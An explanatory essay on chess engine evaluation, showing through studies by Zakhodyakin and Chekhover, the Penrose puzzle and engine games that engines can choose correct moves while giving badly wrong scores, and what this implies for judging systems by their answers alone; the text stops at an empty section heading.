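# Right moves with wrong evaluations: what they show about a chess engine's understanding and about capability tests

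## How a chess engine turns a position into a number and a move

A chess engine, a program that plays and analyses chess, can find the only move that draws a position and, in the same line of output, give a score that indicates a loss. The same calculation produces the right move and the wrong score. Someone who saw only the move would probably credit the engine with understanding the position, but the score is a reason for doubt. This also matters outside chess, because people often test AI systems only by marking their answers. Chess is well suited to studying the problem because engines print their scores and computers have proved the correct result for some positions.

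The number is the engine's *evaluation* of who stands better and by how much. By the usual convention, a positive number favours White and a negative number favours Black.

### True value and tablebases

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides from any position leads to one definite result, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. That result is the position's *true value*. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a mistake as a move that worsens the true value for the player who makes it, for instance by turning a draw into a loss. By this definition, a player who has any legal moves always has at least one that is not a mistake, and no move in a lost position is a mistake, because the value cannot get worse.

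Neither people nor engines can work out the true value of most positions, but programmers have computed it for positions with few pieces. A *tablebase* stores the true value of every such position, up to seven pieces in the standard sets, including kings and pawns. Programmers build it backwards from positions where the game is already over, such as checkmates. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2016 that the seven-piece set took up more than a hundred terabytes. Anyone can use a tablebase to check both moves and evaluations for the positions it covers.

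### Search and static evaluation

Everywhere else an engine has to estimate. It does this by combining *search*, in which it examines future move sequences, with *static evaluation*, in which it scores a single position without looking further ahead.

Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses an old attacking pattern, the Greek gift, to show why neither static evaluation nor search is enough alone. Material is equal, and a static evaluation would give White a small edge at most. But White can give up a bishop for the pawn on h7, beside the black king, and follow with a knight check. Every reply then leads to checkmate or to a loss of material for Black, so searching a few moves ahead shows that White has a large advantage. Search can rarely run to the end of the game, however, so the engine must assign a number to a position that is still undecided.

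The engine uses those numbers to evaluate the position on the board by a rule called *minimax*. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The engine gives each of the six resulting positions a static evaluation.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B | −1.0 | +4.0 | −1.0 |
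| C | −2.0 | +0.9 | −2.0 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, so each white move is worth the lower of its two figures. White picks the move with the highest of these values, so the engine plays A and reports +0.3. Its *principal variation*, the line in which both sides play the moves it scores as best, is A followed by Black's second reply. The +4.0 under B is the highest figure in the table, but it doesn't affect the result because Black would not choose the reply that leads to it.

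The evaluation shown on the screen is therefore the static evaluation of a single position at the end of the principal variation, and if that static evaluation is wrong, so is the one on the screen. But the choice of move depends only on how the six numbers compare, so A can still be the right move even if all six are wrong.

### Two ways to build an engine

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, uses a refinement of minimax called *alpha-beta search*. In the table, once the engine has a value of +0.3 for A and has found that one reply to B leads to −1.0, it can drop B without checking the other reply, because Black can already make B worse than A. The same goes for C. The engine skips two of the six positions and gets the same move and number as full minimax would.

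That saving is not enough. With thirty legal moves at each turn, eight *half-moves* (single moves by one player) already give more than 650 billion sequences. According to Stockfish's documentation, the practical limit of plain minimax is a depth of about eight to ten half-moves. The engine therefore also discards moves that merely look poor, searches doubtful moves to a reduced depth, and searches forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply than the rest. At high depths, version 15.1 effectively considered about 1.5 moves per half-move. Because the search is so selective, it guarantees nothing, and the documentation notes that Stockfish misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

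All this requires a very fast static evaluation. Stockfish uses a small neural network that scores a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Older versions also contained a hand-written formula for factors such as material and king safety. The developers removed this formula in version 16.1 in 2024.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which follows its design, evaluate far fewer positions but use much more computation on each. A large network takes the board as input and produces two outputs. The *policy output* gives each move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth searching. The *value output* estimates the result of the game as a number from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaZero learns both outputs by playing against itself. Training moves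 the value output closer to the results of those games and the policy output closer to the moves the search visited most.

The search then makes many passes through the tree. Each pass starts from the current position and at every step takes the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average of the value outputs collected so far below that move. U is a bonus for moves that the policy output favours or that the search has neglected:

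U = C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy probability of the move, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the position, and C a factor that grows slowly. With N = 100 and C = 1, a move with P = 0.6, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10 has a bonus of about 0.10 and a sum of about 0.20. A second move with P = 0.05, one visit and an average value of 0 has a bonus of 0.25 and a sum of 0.25, so the next pass tries the second move. When a pass reaches a new position, the network scores it, and that score is included in the average of every move along the path.

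In matches and on test positions, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, while its evaluation comes from an average. The most-visited move usually has the best average too, because the search visits moves with good averages more often, but the two can differ. Much of AlphaZero's strength comes from the search. According to Zahavy and colleagues, it is about 1000 points weaker on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, when it simply follows its policy output. A lead of 1000 points corresponds to an expected score of more than 99%.

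Stockfish is currently the strongest chess engine. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that a development version beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 earlier that year in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Season 29. Leela Chess Zero lost the 2025 final. The developers of Stockfish 19 rescored its training positions with a Leela network, so the two designs are no longer fully separate, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent programs would be.

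### What the number means

Engines traditionally gave their evaluations in pawns or *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. This interpretation no longer held once engines used neural networks, whose scores depended less closely on material. Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish developer, documented the change in a November 2022 note, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces. In June 2020, Stockfish won half its games against itself from positions that it scored at 113 centipawns. By July 2022, it scored positions with the same winning chance at 167 centipawns.

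VandeVondele's change fixed the meaning instead. Since version 15.1, as Stockfish's release announcement explains, +1.00 stands for a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The other half is almost entirely draws. The scale is steep around that point. A table in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives these chances for the model of that time:

| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
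|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| +0.50 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| +1.00 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| +1.50 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The developers update the calibration from time to time. On 1 September 2026 they refitted it to about two million games, so a position previously shown as +0.78 now appears as roughly +1.00. According to the note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), only the display changed, and the engine plays the same moves as before.

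Other software converts centipawns to winning chances differently. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) cites the formula of the playing site Lichess, which converts 75 to 125 centipawns to a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61%. An evaluation therefore means little unless the reader knows which program and version produced it.

Leela's evaluation, like AlphaZero's, was at first an expected score in which a draw counted as half a win. A dead draw and a wild position with even chances of winning and losing therefore received the same score. Leela's networks since July 2019 predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains.

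None of these figures is a position's true value, which is a win, a draw or a loss. Stockfish's +1.00 means that an engine of its strength, with about a minute per player for the whole game, wins about half of all positions with that score. This calibration can be accurate for the group but badly wrong for a single position, and rare types of position hardly affect it. A *mis-evaluation* here is an evaluation that points to a different result from the true value, such as +3.00 in a drawn position.

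On Stockfish's scale, one range of scores indicates a proven win instead of an estimate, though both appear in the same column. Since version 16, a score of 200.00 or slightly below means that the search has found a forced way into a position that a tablebase lists as won. A score of 199.50 means that position is fifty half-moves away.

### Where the number goes wrong

The *horizon effect* is an error that occurs when an engine delays an unavoidable event until after the point where its search stops. Suppose White's bishop, worth about three pawns, is trapped and will be captured in four half-moves. White can first sacrifice a pawn that Black has to take, which delays the loss of the bishop by two half-moves. If the search reaches only four half-moves ahead, the line with the sacrifice ends with White one pawn down and the bishop still on the board. That line scores −1, while the line without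 the sacrifice scores −3, so the engine gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop as well.

Two drawing rules cause a different problem because they depend on the earlier moves of the game as well as on the placement of the pieces. Under the rule of *draw by repetition*, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time with the same player to move and the same moves available. Under the *fifty-move rule*, a player can claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's network therefore receives earlier positions and a count towards fifty as part of its input. The fifty-move rule also complicates tablebases, because a forced win may need more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Whether such a position counts as won depends on whether the table was built to account for the rule.

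A repetition is worth exactly zero, so an engine will avoid it whenever its own evaluation is above zero. Klein gives the example of a 2008 online game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Rybka had more material, but the pawns were locked and its rooks could achieve nothing. It avoided the repetition, eventually by making a bad move, and lost.

A *fortress* is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break, so the game is drawn. The attacker can move back and forth for as long as the rules allow, and the defender only has to keep the set-up intact. Search helps little because every line it examines ends with the extra material still on the board, and the static evaluation counts that material in the attacker's favour. The fifty-move rule would make the game a draw, but from a fresh count it takes a hundred half-moves to apply, which is usually beyond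 the end of the search. Even the best engines still have this problem. The blog post *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that two games in the TCEC final of Season 27 ended in a fortress with a rook holding out against a queen, and that in one of them Stockfish's evaluation indicated a win for a while.

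## Two drawn positions that engines judged lost

Fortresses in engine games usually arise by accident, with many pieces on the board and no proof that the position is drawn. Testers who want cleaner cases use a *study*, a composed position with a set task such as "White to play and draw". Gleb Zakhodyakin published one such study in 1929, and the Penrose Institute released a similar puzzle in 2017. In both positions, engines playing White chose moves that hold the draw while scoring the position as heavily lost. One engine later lost Zakhodyakin's position within a few moves, but strong engines held the Penrose position easily.

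The moves below are in standard notation. The letters a to h name the board's columns from White's left, and the numbers 1 to 8 name its rows from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move that doesn't start with one of these letters is a pawn move. A plus sign marks a check, x a capture and =Q a promotion to a queen. Three dots before a move mean Black plays it.

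### Zakhodyakin's study

Albillo (1998), in *Chess Tests*, collected positions that illustrate what he called the "never" concept. A person can see that something will never happen on the board, but the program has no rule for it. His simplest example is a king and bishop against a lone king, where a count of material gives +3.00 although checkmate is impossible. Programmers can add a rule for that ending, but Albillo saw no way to write one for each of the countless others. Hartston (1995) had already used the same word in *Chess*, a newspaper column. In his position Black is a bishop and a pawn ahead, but White wins because a black rook and bishop can never get out.

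In Zakhodyakin's study, White has a king on h4, a bishop on h5 and pawns on f3 and g4. Black has a king on h6 and pawns on c3 and g7. White moves first and cannot stop the c-pawn from becoming a queen, so White's only hope is to make the queen useless.

White starts with 1.g5+, and Black's only legal reply is 1...Kh7. After 2.Bf7 the bishop guards g6 and g8. Black plays 2...c2, and White replies 3.Kh5, which guards h6. Black promotes with 3...c1=Q, but 4.g6+ drives the king to h8, where it is trapped. White's pawn guards h7, the bishop guards g8, and Black's own pawn occupies g7. The bishop and the g-pawn also protect each other. White finishes with 5.Kg4, which brings the king next to the pawn on f3.

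Black now has a queen against a bishop, but a queen can't force checkmate without help from its king. The set-up could fail if the white king ran out of safe moves, because White might then have to move the bishop and let the black king out. According to Albillo, the queen can't force this as long as the white king stays with its pawn. Black can keep giving check, but the game is a draw.

Albillo and several correspondents tried the position on eleven programs, counting different versions separately. All eleven chose 1.g5+. The ten scores Albillo listed ranged from −4.80 to −7.32, as if White were losing by a rook or more. Extra calculation made almost no difference. Rebel Decade 1.2 examined about a million positions and gave −4.80, while version 2.0 took thirty times as long, examined more than 25 million and gave −4.92. Virtual Chess ran for six and a half hours and gave −5.42.

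Albillo's explanation was that the programs chose 1.g5+ because it delays the promotion. Black has to answer the check before pushing the pawn, so he promotes one move later. This fits the scores, but Albillo inferred it from them and did not test it separately.

He also answered the objection that the score doesn't matter if the move is right. He argued that White has to find more than one move, and he played on from the position with Crafty 12.7 to illustrate this.

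After 1.g5+ Kh7 White moved the bishop to g4, and Black replied 2...Kg6. White then pushed the f-pawn and moved the bishop to e6, while Black used those two moves to promote to a queen on c1. Pawn checks on f5 and g6 forced the black king to h7 and then h6. White's king stepped back to g3, and a queen check on e3 drove it to g4.

From there Black forces checkmate in nine moves, starting with a queen check on e4. White's second move had already departed from the solution, because on g4 the bishop no longer guards g6, and the black king got out at once. White later got a pawn to g6, but with the white king on h4 instead of h5, nothing guarded h6, so the black king escaped there. In a similar trial, Chess Genius 1.0 moved its bishop, released the king and soon faced checkmate.

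There is less evidence that the programs would have gone wrong in play than there is for the scores they gave. Albillo described losing continuations for only two of the eleven, both among the weaker set-ups. After a night of analysis, Hiarcs produced the whole correct sequence up to 5.Kg4, and its line then advanced the f-pawn with the king close by, but its analysis still did not indicate a draw.

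Chess Genius 5.0 also found the whole sequence of five correct moves, almost instantly, but its score was wrong throughout. Ed Panek, one of Albillo's correspondents, set up the position after 5.Kg4, with the black king already shut in, and the program still scored Black ahead by 5.63. He then let it play both sides. After one more move each, he expected White to lose the pawn and the game, but he did not report a result.

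### Chekhover's study

Albillo's next position, a 1952 study by Vitaly Chekhover, contains the same idea, but the programs failed to find the first move. White has a king on g2, a bishop on f5 and pawns on f2 and h2. Black has a king on h4 and pawns on e2 and g5. White again moves first and needs a draw.

The solution is 1.Bg4, which offers the bishop and attacks the pawn on e2. If the black king takes the bishop, 2.f3+ gives White time to bring the king to f2 and stop the pawn. Black therefore promotes with 1...e1=Q, and 2.h3 leaves the black king with no square to go to. The h-pawn protects the bishop, and the bishop blocks Black's g-pawn.

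All five programs that Albillo listed for this study chose 1.h3 instead, which loses. Four of them had also been among the eleven in the first test:

| Program | Zakhodyakin: score for 1.g5+, which draws | Chekhover: score for 1.h3, which loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chess Genius 1.0 | −5.54 | −6.06 |
| Chess Genius 5.0 | −6.15 | −6.57 |
| Rebel Decade 2.0 | −4.92 | −5.12 |
| Crafty 12.7 | −4.87 | −5.29 |

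The programs happened to pick the saving move in only one of the two positions. They rated both as lost by about the same amount, so nobody could tell from these scores which one it was.

The longest run shows how the error arose. Crafty 12.9 calculated for nearly 27 hours, but its score barely changed, from −5.327 after less than a second to −5.285 at the end. Its principal variation began 1.h3 e1=Q 2.Bg4, which reaches the same position as the solution with White's two moves in the opposite order. The order makes no difference if Black promotes at once, but after 1.h3 Black can play 1...g4 first. This opens g5 for the king, White can no longer build the cage, and Black wins. Crafty's principal variation contained the wrong reply, and the engine scored the resulting fortress as lost anyway, so its scores gave no reason to choose 1.Bg4 over 1.h3.

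Albillo doubted that faster computers would solve the problem. A program that searched a hundred half-moves ahead would find the fifty-move draw if the fortress were already on the board, but not if the fortress first appeared at the end of the line it was examining, where only the static evaluation applies. If it were attacking, it would then score the position at perhaps +7.00 and might give up a real win for a draw.

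Each of these two studies has seven pieces, so an engine with access to the standard tablebases can now look up the result instead of judging whether the cage holds.

### The Penrose position

The second position has far too many pieces for a tablebase. Sir Roger Penrose, the mathematician and physicist, has long argued that human understanding involves more than computation. In March 2017 his new institute published a chess problem meant to defeat computers but be solvable by people. According to press reports reproduced by ChessBase (2017), an average player should see that White can draw, while a computer would normally consider the position a win for Black. The reports also claimed that Black's three bishops would force the computer into a search beyond all the computing power on Earth. The institute hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers. James Tagg, its co-founder, said that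 the chess program Fritz had made three-quarters of a billion calculations and reached the wrong answer.

White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. White moves first.

The position is a draw, though it looks hopeless for White, because Black can move only the bishops. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are all jammed together on the left of the board. The three bishops are on dark squares, which they can never leave, so they can't attack White's king or pawns, which are all on light squares. White's king can always move diagonally to another light square, so White never has to move a pawn. To keep the draw, White moves the king about and leaves the rooks alone.

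Engines gave enormous scores for Black all the same:

| Engine | Evaluation | Length of the analysis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 12 | −33.56 | more than 14 hours | Andrade and colleagues |
| Fritz 13 | −31.72 | not stated | ChessBase |
| Houdini 5.01 Pro | −24.91 | 34 half-moves | ChessBase |
| Komodo 10 | −33.13 | 10 minutes | Dann Corbit |
| Houdini 5 Standard | −25.03 | 10 minutes | Dann Corbit |

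The Fritz 12 figure comes from *Solving a hypothetical chess problem* (Andrade, Tirado and colleagues, 2019). Corbit, who posts regularly on computer-chess forums, shared his results in zenpawn's thread *Penrose Puzzle*. Black is 29 pawns ahead by the traditional values of nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop. The scores fall on either side of that figure, so they seem to reflect little besides material.

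The engines nevertheless played the position correctly. White has seven legal moves. Fritz 12 gave the four king moves the same score, −33.56, and calculated that the three pawn moves allow checkmate in 13, 8 and 6 moves. Komodo and Houdini both chose 1.Kf3. In the physics forum thread *Can you solve Penrose's chess problem and win a bonus prize?*, a user called PAllen reported that a fifteen-year-old program scored the position at 22 for Black but made no mistakes, even at one second a move.

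The first move is also a weak test. A user named Jouni complained in zenpawn's thread that all four king moves draw. A program choosing at random among the seven legal moves would therefore keep the draw more often than not on its first turn, though it would soon play a losing move if it kept choosing at random.

### The institute's later account

In an explanation reproduced on the website Futility Closet, Penrose later accepted that programs such as Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they do not understand the position. Their scores pointed to a win for Black while they played the moves that drew.

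He added that some programs did lose, but as Black and on a low skill setting. They refused a draw by repetition, gave up their bishops one after another, and finally blundered, which let White's c6 pawn queen. Penrose said that this took trickery and a great deal of patience. Rybka lost to Nakamura in much the same way. A wrong score is therefore more dangerous for the side with the bishops. White already has reason to avoid the pawn moves, but Black has to accept a draw even though the score shows Black winning.

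Talnivarr_the_Sleeper, in *Professor Penrose' puzzle*, posted a longer extract from the same explanation. According to Penrose, most people who wrote in, especially practised players, saw the answer immediately, while a few got it wrong. Other forum users found the account disappointing. The institute had invited readers to look for a win as well as a draw, but the only win depended on a weakened opponent.

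Penrose nevertheless made a stronger claim later. In a 2018 text quoted by Andrade and colleagues, he writes that Fritz, set at grandmaster level, "blunders dreadfully" and is soon checkmated by White. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that Fritz drew and that only programs on a low setting lost. Andrade and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter, because they had Fritz 12 analyse the starting position but did not play it out. A hundred-move win for White had also circulated on the internet in 2017. Mathieu Cloutier, a contributor to *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers* (2017), called it a case of Black helping White and asked which engine had made the losing bishop move.

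### Does the wrong number matter?

Corbit thought that a wrong score did not affect an engine's chances of drawing. He guessed that every strong engine would mis-evaluate the position and still draw it. He also suggested that the scores could be called correct, since Black does have a huge material advantage. That defence works only if the score just counts material. Most users would read −33 as a forecast of the result, and that forecast is wrong because the position is a draw.

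Cloutier and Paul Bonham argued over the same point. Bonham held that playing correctly didn't matter, because Penrose had asked whether an engine could assess the position correctly. Cloutier replied that there was no mystery. When he played the position forward with Komodo and Houdini, their scores dropped to 0.00 as soon as their search could reach the fifty-move limit. He thought any engine would have scored the starting position correctly if the rule's limit had been fifteen or twenty moves.

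Other trials support him. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, found that Fritz 13 recognised the draw within seconds after he removed two of the three bishops, but not after he removed only one. The stalemated queen and rooks were still on the board, so the extra bishops must have caused the difficulty by multiplying the sequences to be searched. H G Muller, another contributor to zenpawn's thread, rejected the claim about all the computing power on Earth. He wrote that once a program had worked out which pieces could never move, it would only have to solve an ending with three bishops against a king, which would take about a tenth of a second. No engine of the time did this, so they were limited by their method rather than by computing power.

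Arpad Rusz, a contributor to the same discussion, changed the position so that moving the king around was no longer enough. Several of Black's pieces are still locked in, but White now has more pawns and can force a win. Two of those pawns, on d5 and e4, occupy light squares that the white king needs. White gives them up with 1.d6 and 2.e5, and the king then travels through e4, d5 and e6 to d7, where it helps the remaining pawns force checkmate.

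In *Penrose Puzzle*, Martan tried this version on several engines. A Stockfish variant designed to find checkmates examined more than ten billion positions in five minutes and was still proposing king moves, with a score of −9.74. Martan ran Komodo 10.4 with *null-move pruning* switched off. With this shortcut, an engine lets one side skip a turn and abandons the line if that side still stands well. Komodo also started at about −10, but it found 1.d6 after twenty seconds and a forced checkmate within eighty.

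With the shortcut switched on, Komodo also chose 1.d6, but for some minutes it scored the position 0.00. Again the move was correct and the evaluation wrong, though here the engine rated a won position as a draw. After thirteen minutes the score had reached only +0.61. Rusz's version also weakens any conclusion from the original puzzle. An engine that has overlooked a win also moves its king about with a score of −10, so the same behaviour in the drawn position can't be a sign that it has recognised the fortress.

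### Friedel's better test

In *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, Friedel (2017) recalled a 1979 game between David Levy, an international master, and the program CHESS 4.8. Levy had a queen against the program's c-pawn, which was one step from promotion. The program evaluated its position as completely lost, but it defended perfectly and drew.

Friedel considered the Penrose position a poor test for this reason, and offered another position that he had published in a computer magazine in 1992. Cloutier dates that position to 1912. White is behind in material by about eight pawns on the engines' scale, and can draw only by giving up a bishop with 1.Ba4+. After 1...Kxa4, White plays the pawn moves b3+, c4+, d5+, e6+ and finally f5. The first four pushes are checks, so Black has to keep moving the king while White closes the board. The wall of pawns then keeps out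 all of Black's extra pieces.

In the Penrose position White already has a fortress and only has to avoid breaking it, whereas in Friedel's position White has to sacrifice a piece to build one. An engine that evaluates the fortress by counting material has no basis for choosing the sacrifice, which makes White's bad score worse. Friedel reported that engines playing White chose the wrong plan and lost, and PAllen wrote that all programs at the time failed this test. Neither published the engines' analysis, and both were writing about programs from before neural-network evaluation became widespread.

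Leela Chess Zero has since built a fortress of this kind in an April 2025 game against Stockfish, and The Spectator gives the moves. On move 47 Leela, playing Black, gave up its queen for a position that White's queen and rooks could not enter. Stockfish did not recognise the fortress. It regrouped for more than thirty moves and then sacrificed a rook, its only way to try to win, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. Leela's choice is better evidence than a king move in the Penrose position, because it went against the material count. Even so, the move alone does not show whether Leela evaluated the position as a draw. Zahavy and colleagues had already tested a modified AlphaZero on Penrose-type positions in 2023.

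### Illescas's rule and Lamford's position

Friedel's article also contained a proposal for recognising fortresses automatically. Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster and computer scientist, had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He suggested to his colleague Murray Campbell that if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation, and that evaluation stays stable, there is no win. As far as he knew, nobody had put this rule into an engine.

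The rule fits parts of the Penrose data well. Fritz 12 gave all four king moves an identical score. Another engine in Corbit's tests gave a score of −27.98 at a depth of 17 half-moves and the same score at 63. Komodo fits the rule less well. Its score drifted from about −29 to −33 and took roughly a minute to settle, so an engine using the rule would need a way to determine how long to wait.

In Chekhover's study, Crafty's score hardly changed in 27 hours and the position really was a draw, but the move Crafty had chosen was a losing one. Even when a stable score is right about the position, it does not guarantee that the chosen move preserves the result. In Rusz's position, an engine that had not yet found 1.d6 might rate several king moves as equally good, with a steady score, and wrongly judge the position a draw.

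Illescas added a drawing study of his own, in which White gives up a rook for a knight and then closes the right side of the board. In the main line Black declines the rook with 1...Rf8, and after 2.g3 White soon has to give up the rook anyway, on h6. A reader reported that the engine Chiron 2 instantly found 1.Rxb7 and scored it 0.00. But the line it displayed continued with 1...Rxb7, which lets White close the position easily, instead of Illescas's more difficult 1...Rf8. Another reader's copy of Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 3.5 in the study's starting position.

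People can also mistake a position for a fortress. In an earlier version of the same study, from 2006, Illescas believed that 1.Rxb7 would draw until he found that Black could reply 1...Rf8 and eventually bring the rook round to h1, behind White's defences.

A reader, Zvi Mendlowitz, posted a 1981 position by Paul Lamford as a further warning. White, the stronger side, seems to be stuck behind a wall of pawns, but the task is for White to play and win. Another reader proposed a long winning line that includes a queen sacrifice, then found a black king move that refutes it. A third thought the sacrifice was right but that White had to place the rooks better first. None of them gave a complete solution, so the discussion supports Lamford's claim without proving it. If the claim is right, Illescas's rule would give the wrong answer here. White could move back and forth for a long time with the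 same score, and a program using the rule would declare a draw when White should be preparing the breakthrough.

Joshua Green, who also commented on the article, thought a person would probably call both Illescas's and Lamford's positions drawn, while a computer would probably call both won for the stronger side. Each would be right about one position and wrong about the other. Green thought false fortresses were probably far more common than real ones, in which case favouring the side with extra material would usually give the better evaluation. He gave no figures for either kind. Another reader guessed that a fortress detector might use 1 to 5% of an engine's computing time and help in 0.001% of positions, too few to justify the time in a program built to win games. Markoff's more practical suggestion, in *Penrose Puzzle*, was to train a neural network on positions that strong engines had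 scored as heavily one-sided but that had ended in draws.

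## How a wrong evaluation can give the right move, and when it stops doing so

An engine plays the move it evaluates highest, so a wrong evaluation affects its play only if it changes which move ranks first. In the Penrose position, Fritz 12 scored White's king moves far too low but still ranked them above the losing pawn moves.

### The ordering condition

Take the best move, a*, and a rival, a. Let v be the true value of a move for the side to play, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the engine's evaluation uses the same scale, it equals v plus an error, e. The engine ranks the best move above the rival when

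v(a*) + e(a*) > v(a) + e(a)

Moving the errors to one side gives

v(a*) − v(a) > e(a) − e(a*)

The left side is the gap in true value between the two moves, and the right side is the amount by which the errors favour the rival. An error that both moves share cancels out. If the engine scores every move 0.4 too low, both errors are −0.4, so their difference is zero and the engine chooses the same move as it would with perfect evaluations.

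Suppose the best move draws and the rival loses, so the gap is 0.5, and suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so a typical error is as large as the gap. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and the engine picks the better move about 76% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.96, the standard deviation of their difference falls to 0.5 × √(2 × 0.04), or about 0.14, and the engine picks the better move about 99.98% of the time, even though the individual evaluations are just as inaccurate.

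The difference is larger when there are more ways to go wrong:

| Losing alternatives to the drawing move | Right choice, independent errors | Right choice, errors correlated at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 32% | 99.8% |

Evaluation errors in chess are often correlated across candidate moves because one move changes little on the board. After any king move in the Penrose position, Black's queen and rooks are still locked in, and the static evaluation still counts them at full value.

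### When only some moves carry the error

The position on the board is the *root* of the search, and the positions where its lines end are the *leaves*. If a fortress is already on the board, nearly every leaf contains it, so nearly every move gets the same wrong score. If the fortress is only a possibility, some moves lead to it and others don't, so the error affects how the engine ranks them.

For example, an attacking engine might have to choose between a real win that it scores at +2.00 and a fortress that it scores at +7.00 but is really a draw. On Stockfish 15.1's scale, +2.00 corresponds to an expected score of 0.9985, and +7.00 to practically 1. The engine therefore scores the win 0.0015 too low and the fortress 0.5 too high. Together, these errors favour the fortress by 0.5015, slightly more than the true gap of 0.5 between a win and a draw, so the engine gives up the win. Even if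 it evaluated the win perfectly, the two options would only score equally.

Albillo gave simpler examples from endings. A program with a bishop and a pawn might give up the pawn to keep the bishop, because a bishop counts for more. But a king and pawn can often beat a lone king, while a king and bishop never can. Two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, but they often can if the defender also has a pawn, because the defender can then move the pawn when the king is trapped. A program that captures the pawn gains a point by its own count but may give up a winning position.

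People make the same mistake. Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* describes a game in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen in a closed position and Arshak Petrosian took it, although the extra material was of little use there. According to Copeland, an engine would take the queen just as readily. He says that results vary between engines, and that neural-network engines give material less weight than older ones do but still have trouble with such positions.

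A defending engine has the reverse problem and may fail to build a fortress, as in Friedel's position.

### Refusing a draw

A wrong score can also be harmless for a long time and then suddenly make the engine lose. The best-known case is Rybka's 2008 loss to Nakamura in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, who watched such games live on the Internet Chess Club, recalls in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that other strong players were also getting draws by closing the position, and that the engine kept repeating the same strategic mistakes.

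Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked. He then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, which left Rybka well ahead in material. As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw, which Copeland calls a serious error. Nakamura later broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

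The ordering condition explains how an engine can play worse after some of its evaluations become correct. Suppose an engine scores every quiet move at +3.00 in a blocked position that is really drawn, and a losing pawn push at +1.00. As long as the fifty-move limit lies beyond its search, it plays quiet moves and keeps the draw. Once the search reaches the limit, the quiet moves drop to 0.00, which is correct. The pawn push restarts the count, so its score stays at +1.00 and the engine plays it.

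These scores are invented, because Copeland does not give Rybka's actual scores. He reports that the engine was in severe time trouble and overlooked a fortress, so the wrong evaluation was probably not the only cause of the loss. With more time, Rybka's search might have shown that the pawn push was bad.

Refusing a draw does not always lose. Ed Panek, the correspondent who tested Chess Genius for Albillo, once reached a similar position against a computer on an online chess server. The computer kept declining his draw offers but had not yet damaged its position when he finally had to leave the game, which was then ruled a draw.

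The side that wrongly appears to be losing, as White did in the Penrose position, is safer because a draw looks like an improvement. In a chess column for Business Standard, Devangshu Datta writes that engines also often misjudge endings with a queen against a well-defended rook and pawn, but still find the best moves for both sides.

### A right move with no plan behind it

Albillo thought the engine chose the correct first move in Zakhodyakin's study because the move delayed the promotion of Black's pawn. If he was right, the errors favoured the best move rather than merely cancelling out, because a search of limited depth tends to score a move too highly when it postpones a bad outcome. The same error would also favour a useless check that postponed the promotion.

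This kind of luck may not last. Crafty put its bishop on the wrong square on the next move. Its evaluation did not favour the fortress, so once the delaying check was gone, nothing led it to choose the right square.

The solution has five white moves. If an engine had a 76% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all five only about 25% of the time. At 99.98% per move, it would almost always succeed. A single correct move is therefore weak evidence about a plan unless the engine's reason for choosing it also applies to the moves that follow.

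### How much a wrong evaluation can cost

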